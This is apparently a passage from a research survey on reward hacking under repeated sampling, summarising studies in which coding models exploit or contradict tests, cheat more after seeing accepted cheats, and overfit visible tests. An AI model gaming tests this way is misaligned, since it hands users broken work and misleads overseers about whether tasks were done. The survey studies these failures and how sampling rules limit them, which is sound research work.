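In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. One test expects a wrong answer in the "one-off" version, while in the "conflicting" version two tests expect different answers to the same question. They told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any pass is an exploit.

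GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to large software projects, but on only 2.9% of one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained programming problems. Even if a task had a pass rate of only 2.9%, an engineer who restarted it until a program passed would always get an exploit, after an average of 34 runs.

GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks fell from 92% to 1% with a stricter prompt, which told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. In a separate experiment on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting models end a run by asking for human help cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Like a cap on attempts, the option to ask for help works only if the engineer accepts that some tasks will end without a pass.

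Zhong and colleagues also compared allowing one submission with allowing up to ten, with feedback after each failure. Averaged over the models, allowing more submissions raised the cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.

If each submission independently had a 33% chance of cheating successfully, ten submissions would produce at least one successful cheat in 98% of runs. The actual rise was only five points, which suggests that some combinations of model and task nearly always lead to cheating and others almost never do, or that models seldom change their approach after a failure.

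Models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. This agrees with the mathematics results, where false passes per draw fell as problems got harder. The researchers suggest that a model may need to understand a task fairly well even to cheat on it.

These rates may not apply to ordinary work. *CheatBench* (2026), which measures cheating in several kinds of task, cautions that an obviously impossible task can make it unclear what the user expects of the model.

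### When later attempts can see earlier ones

The 1/p bound holds only if the base distribution stays fixed, and several 2026 studies show how easily that distribution shifts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a stated rule. The agents cheated in 4 of 68 cases when they weren't told how acceptance worked, and in 30 of 68 when one added sentence said that code which passes the visible tests is accepted.

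The added sentence raised the pass rate on the faulty test from 6% to 44%, so 1/p fell from 17 to 2.3, but every pass was a cheat. A system that retried without limit would have returned a cheat with or without the sentence, while a system that made one attempt would have done so about seven times as often with it.

Seeing other attempts had an even larger effect. In one experiment, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left the cheats in the shared record, the rate among agents who saw one fell to 34%, still above the 7% for agents working alone. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

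The effect carried over to new problems within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, agents cheated on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. An engineer who wants independent draws should therefore start each attempt in a new conversation and keep rejected outputs out of it.

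Memory of an agent's own successes has a similar effect. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played a series of games while remembering the earlier ones. Three models often needed several games to discover a way to cheat, but after cheating once they almost always did it again. Two others never cheated in this setting. But repeated failure does not seem necessary for cheating. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22% of impossible tasks, while its sister models Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 cheated on less than 3%. Ghosh also found that longer runs of failed tests did not precede the cheating.

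Many coding agents revise one program repeatedly instead of starting over. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 30 large tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features. Nearly all agents eventually passed almost all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests were often much lower. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the system chose which version to revise.

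More revisions did not reliably close the gap, and among the worst tenth of cases it often grew. The gap was also larger on bigger tasks. In the worst tenth, it rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of a reference solution. The relevant pass rate for estimating the multiplier is that of independent first drafts. An engineer who used the final pass rate would get a value near 1 and miss the problem, because the agents had already revised their programs to fit the tests.

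Zhao and colleagues attribute the whole gap to gaming of the tests, which seems too strong. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many failures were honest mistakes. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones isn't enough to show that a model cheated. It counts only confirmed cheating, as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests. That share is also the relevant one for first-accepted sampling, which returns only passing outputs. But an honest bug can add as much hidden cost as a deliberate shortcut.

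### Best-of-N with a graded score

Huang and colleagues compared best-of-N with a more cautious sampler on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A learned reward model scored each answer. As N grew, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the average score of its chosen answers remained high.

Their sampler implements the rule described earlier, in which an output's density ratio grows with its score above a cutoff, as first-accepted sampling with a random check. It draws a batch of answers and sets the cutoff from their scores. It then rejects any answer below the cutoff and accepts each of the others with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff.

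With a cutoff of 90 in the coding example, the sampler would accept the harness code every time it was drawn, the special-casing code 90% of the time and the polished solution half the time. It would need about 18.5 draws on average, and its expected hidden cost would be 3.3, compared with 1.9 for a 0.1-quantilizer. Among outputs that can pass, the sampler still favors those with higher scores, but a separate setting, not N, limits how strongly it favors them. On GSM8K, its accuracy did not fall as N grew, and beyond a certain point extra draws stopped raising the average score.

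*From Curiosity to Caution* reports the decline for the language model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the same reward model. Best-of-N accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The paper describes Huang and colleagues' sampler as too conservative because it restrains all unusual answers, including good ones.

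Its alternative lowers the scores of answers that look unusual to the reward model. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and a large prediction error marks an answer as unusual. With this penalty, accuracy on GSM8K was still 81.1% at N = 512. But the penalty does not limit the multiplier, so an exploit that resembles ordinary answers could still become up to 512 times as likely.

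Gui and colleagues wanted to identify in advance which reward models would fail this way. Their tail-calibration measure, described earlier, compares the highest-scoring answers to a prompt with a random answer. It depends only on the ranking, so stretching or compressing the scores doesn't change it.

The first simulations used up to 512 draws. As the theory of error tails predicts, more draws never reduced true value when errors followed a bell curve. When errors had somewhat heavier, exponential tails, the benefit leveled off. With much heavier tails, true value rose and then fell. For one distribution with only slightly heavy tails, true value was still rising at 512 draws, although in theory it must eventually fall.

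The failures were worse when errors were largest for the worst outputs. In some of these cases, selection ended with a lower value than a random draw, even when the errors followed a bell curve. In one failing case, the score still ranked about 83% of pairs correctly.

Failures were rarer with real reward models. On two sets of mathematics problems, with 256 answers per problem, the one clear failure occurred when a reward model was given the answers without the questions. In that case, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen six percentage points by N = 256. In the survey of 65 combinations described earlier, the few failures were all in code generation, and the measure was about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a cap on N would help. These results concern learned scores and at most 256 answers, so they don't show that unit tests are safe on other kinds of tasks or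 with unlimited retries.

### Robots choosing among 75 actions

A wrong choice can do physical damage when the outputs are movements. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested best-of-N on a simulated robot arm. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a second simulation predicted the result of each and scored its safety and progress. The researchers deliberately made these predictions inaccurate, for example by shifting objects about 10 centimeters at random or making the simulated arm respond too strongly.

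Across 60 cases, choosing among 75 candidates was still slightly better than taking the first one. Safe completions rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, and safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. With perfect predictions, violations fell to 4.5%, so prediction errors removed most of the safety benefit.

Results on some tasks got worse as N increased. On the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands, with an arm that responded too strongly, safe completion fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The researchers chose these tasks because they showed the effect clearly, and each figure comes from only 50 episodes.

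One of their rules combined a check with maximization. It discarded every action that the simulation predicted would be unsafe, then took the remaining action with the highest progress score. When the number of candidates increased from five to 75, the number of unsafe actions it selected rose from 95 to 161. The count leaves out situations in which the rule selects nothing, so part of this rise may come from situations where none of the first five candidates looked safe but a later one did.

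First-accepted sampling would use the same safety check but return the first action that passed. In any given situation, that action would be equally likely to be unsafe whether the system could draw five candidates or 75. More candidates would only raise the chance that one passes. Khattar and colleagues did not test this rule, but they did test a softer form of best-of-N that sometimes picks lower-scoring actions. With the over-responsive arm, its best setting raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and lowered violations from 9.5% to 7.2%, but no single setting was best for every kind of error.

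### Stopping at an acceptable answer

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, built a system intermediate between best-of-N and first-accepted sampling. It draws a small batch, compares the best answer so far with a threshold, and either stops or draws another batch. If no answer meets the threshold after the last batch, the system can decline to answer.

A threshold requires a score that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, but most reward models learn only which of two answers is better. Rho and Lee therefore trained their reward model on choices that included rejecting both answers. A score above zero means the model predicts that a person would prefer the answer to no answer.

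A threshold of zero becomes less reliable as the number of draws grows, because a single mistaken score is enough for a bad answer to pass. Suppose every answer to a hard prompt is bad, but 5% score above zero by mistake. The best of 16 draws then passes 56% of the time, and the best of 32 passes 81% of the time.

Rho and Lee raise the threshold to offset these extra chances. If F(t) is the fraction of answers to hard prompts that score t or less, the threshold t after N draws satisfies

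F(t)ᴺ = F(0).

The left side is the chance that all N answers fall at or below the new threshold, and the right side is the chance that one answer falls at or below zero. In the example, the threshold for the best of 16 must pass only about one answer in 312, and the threshold for the best of 32 one in 624. A system that checks after 16 draws and again after 32 still has two chances to make a mistake, so its chance of accepting a bad answer is 7.4% instead of the intended 5%.

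The experiment used a small language model that continued movie reviews in a positive tone, with a separate sentiment classifier supplying the true value. In ordinary best-of-N, the number of bad answers that the reward model rated acceptable rose from 104 at N = 1 to 210 at N = 32. Using two batches of 16 with rising thresholds reduced that number to 63, while average quality fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466 on a scale from −1 to 1. Using a fixed threshold of zero instead made the system over 22% faster than best-of-N on average.

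A rising threshold helps if higher scores are better evidence of quality, as they seem to have been in this test. It could do harm in the coding example, where raising the threshold from 90 to 99 would eventually exclude every legitimate program and leave only exploits. Fewer attempts would limit the harm in both cases.

### Carey's quantilizers

Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed score. In Mountain Car, a car was meant to reach a finish line quickly, but the score rewarded being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot was meant to move forward without falling, but the score rewarded leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the score was the game's own, which left out a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points indefinitely.

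Each quantilizer learned to imitate the highest-scoring fraction q of human demonstrations, with q as low as 0.01. Carey compared them with agents that imitated all the demonstrations and with agents trained to maximize the score. The maximizers exploited the flawed score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers achieved better true performance.

Quantilizers compared less favorably with plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation, but those with larger q did little better. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball was the only task where the theory guaranteed a limit on quantilizers' losses, because its hidden reward was never positive.

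A shortage of demonstrations may explain part of this. The top 1% of the 380 pinball games was about four games, while the top 1% in Hopper was about 38 runs. An agent that learns from four games may play badly even if all four were excellent. The theorem describes exact sampling from the top fraction, which first-accepted sampling achieves without further training.

### Hidden cost at different pass rates

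None of these experiments measured how hidden cost changes with the pass rate. Rao and colleagues compared results across different problems, ImpossibleBench fixed the honest success rate at zero, and *Accepted but Wrong* tightened its check only once. None compared first-accepted sampling with a quantilizer on the same outputs either.

A direct test would draw many independent outputs for each task, score them, and have someone assess each one's harm without relying on the score. Researchers could then raise the threshold step by step on the same outputs and compare the increase in harm with the increase in 1/p. Stroebl and colleagues published their programs, so anyone can compare pass rates with the share of wrong programs across exercises. But the extended tests show only that a program is wrong, not how much damage it would do, and the researchers assigned the costs themselves.

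Rare, severe harm would be the hardest to measure. With a pass rate of 2%, 200 draws produce about four passing outputs. Even if all four are harmless, the 95% confidence interval for the share of passes that are exploits still includes one half.
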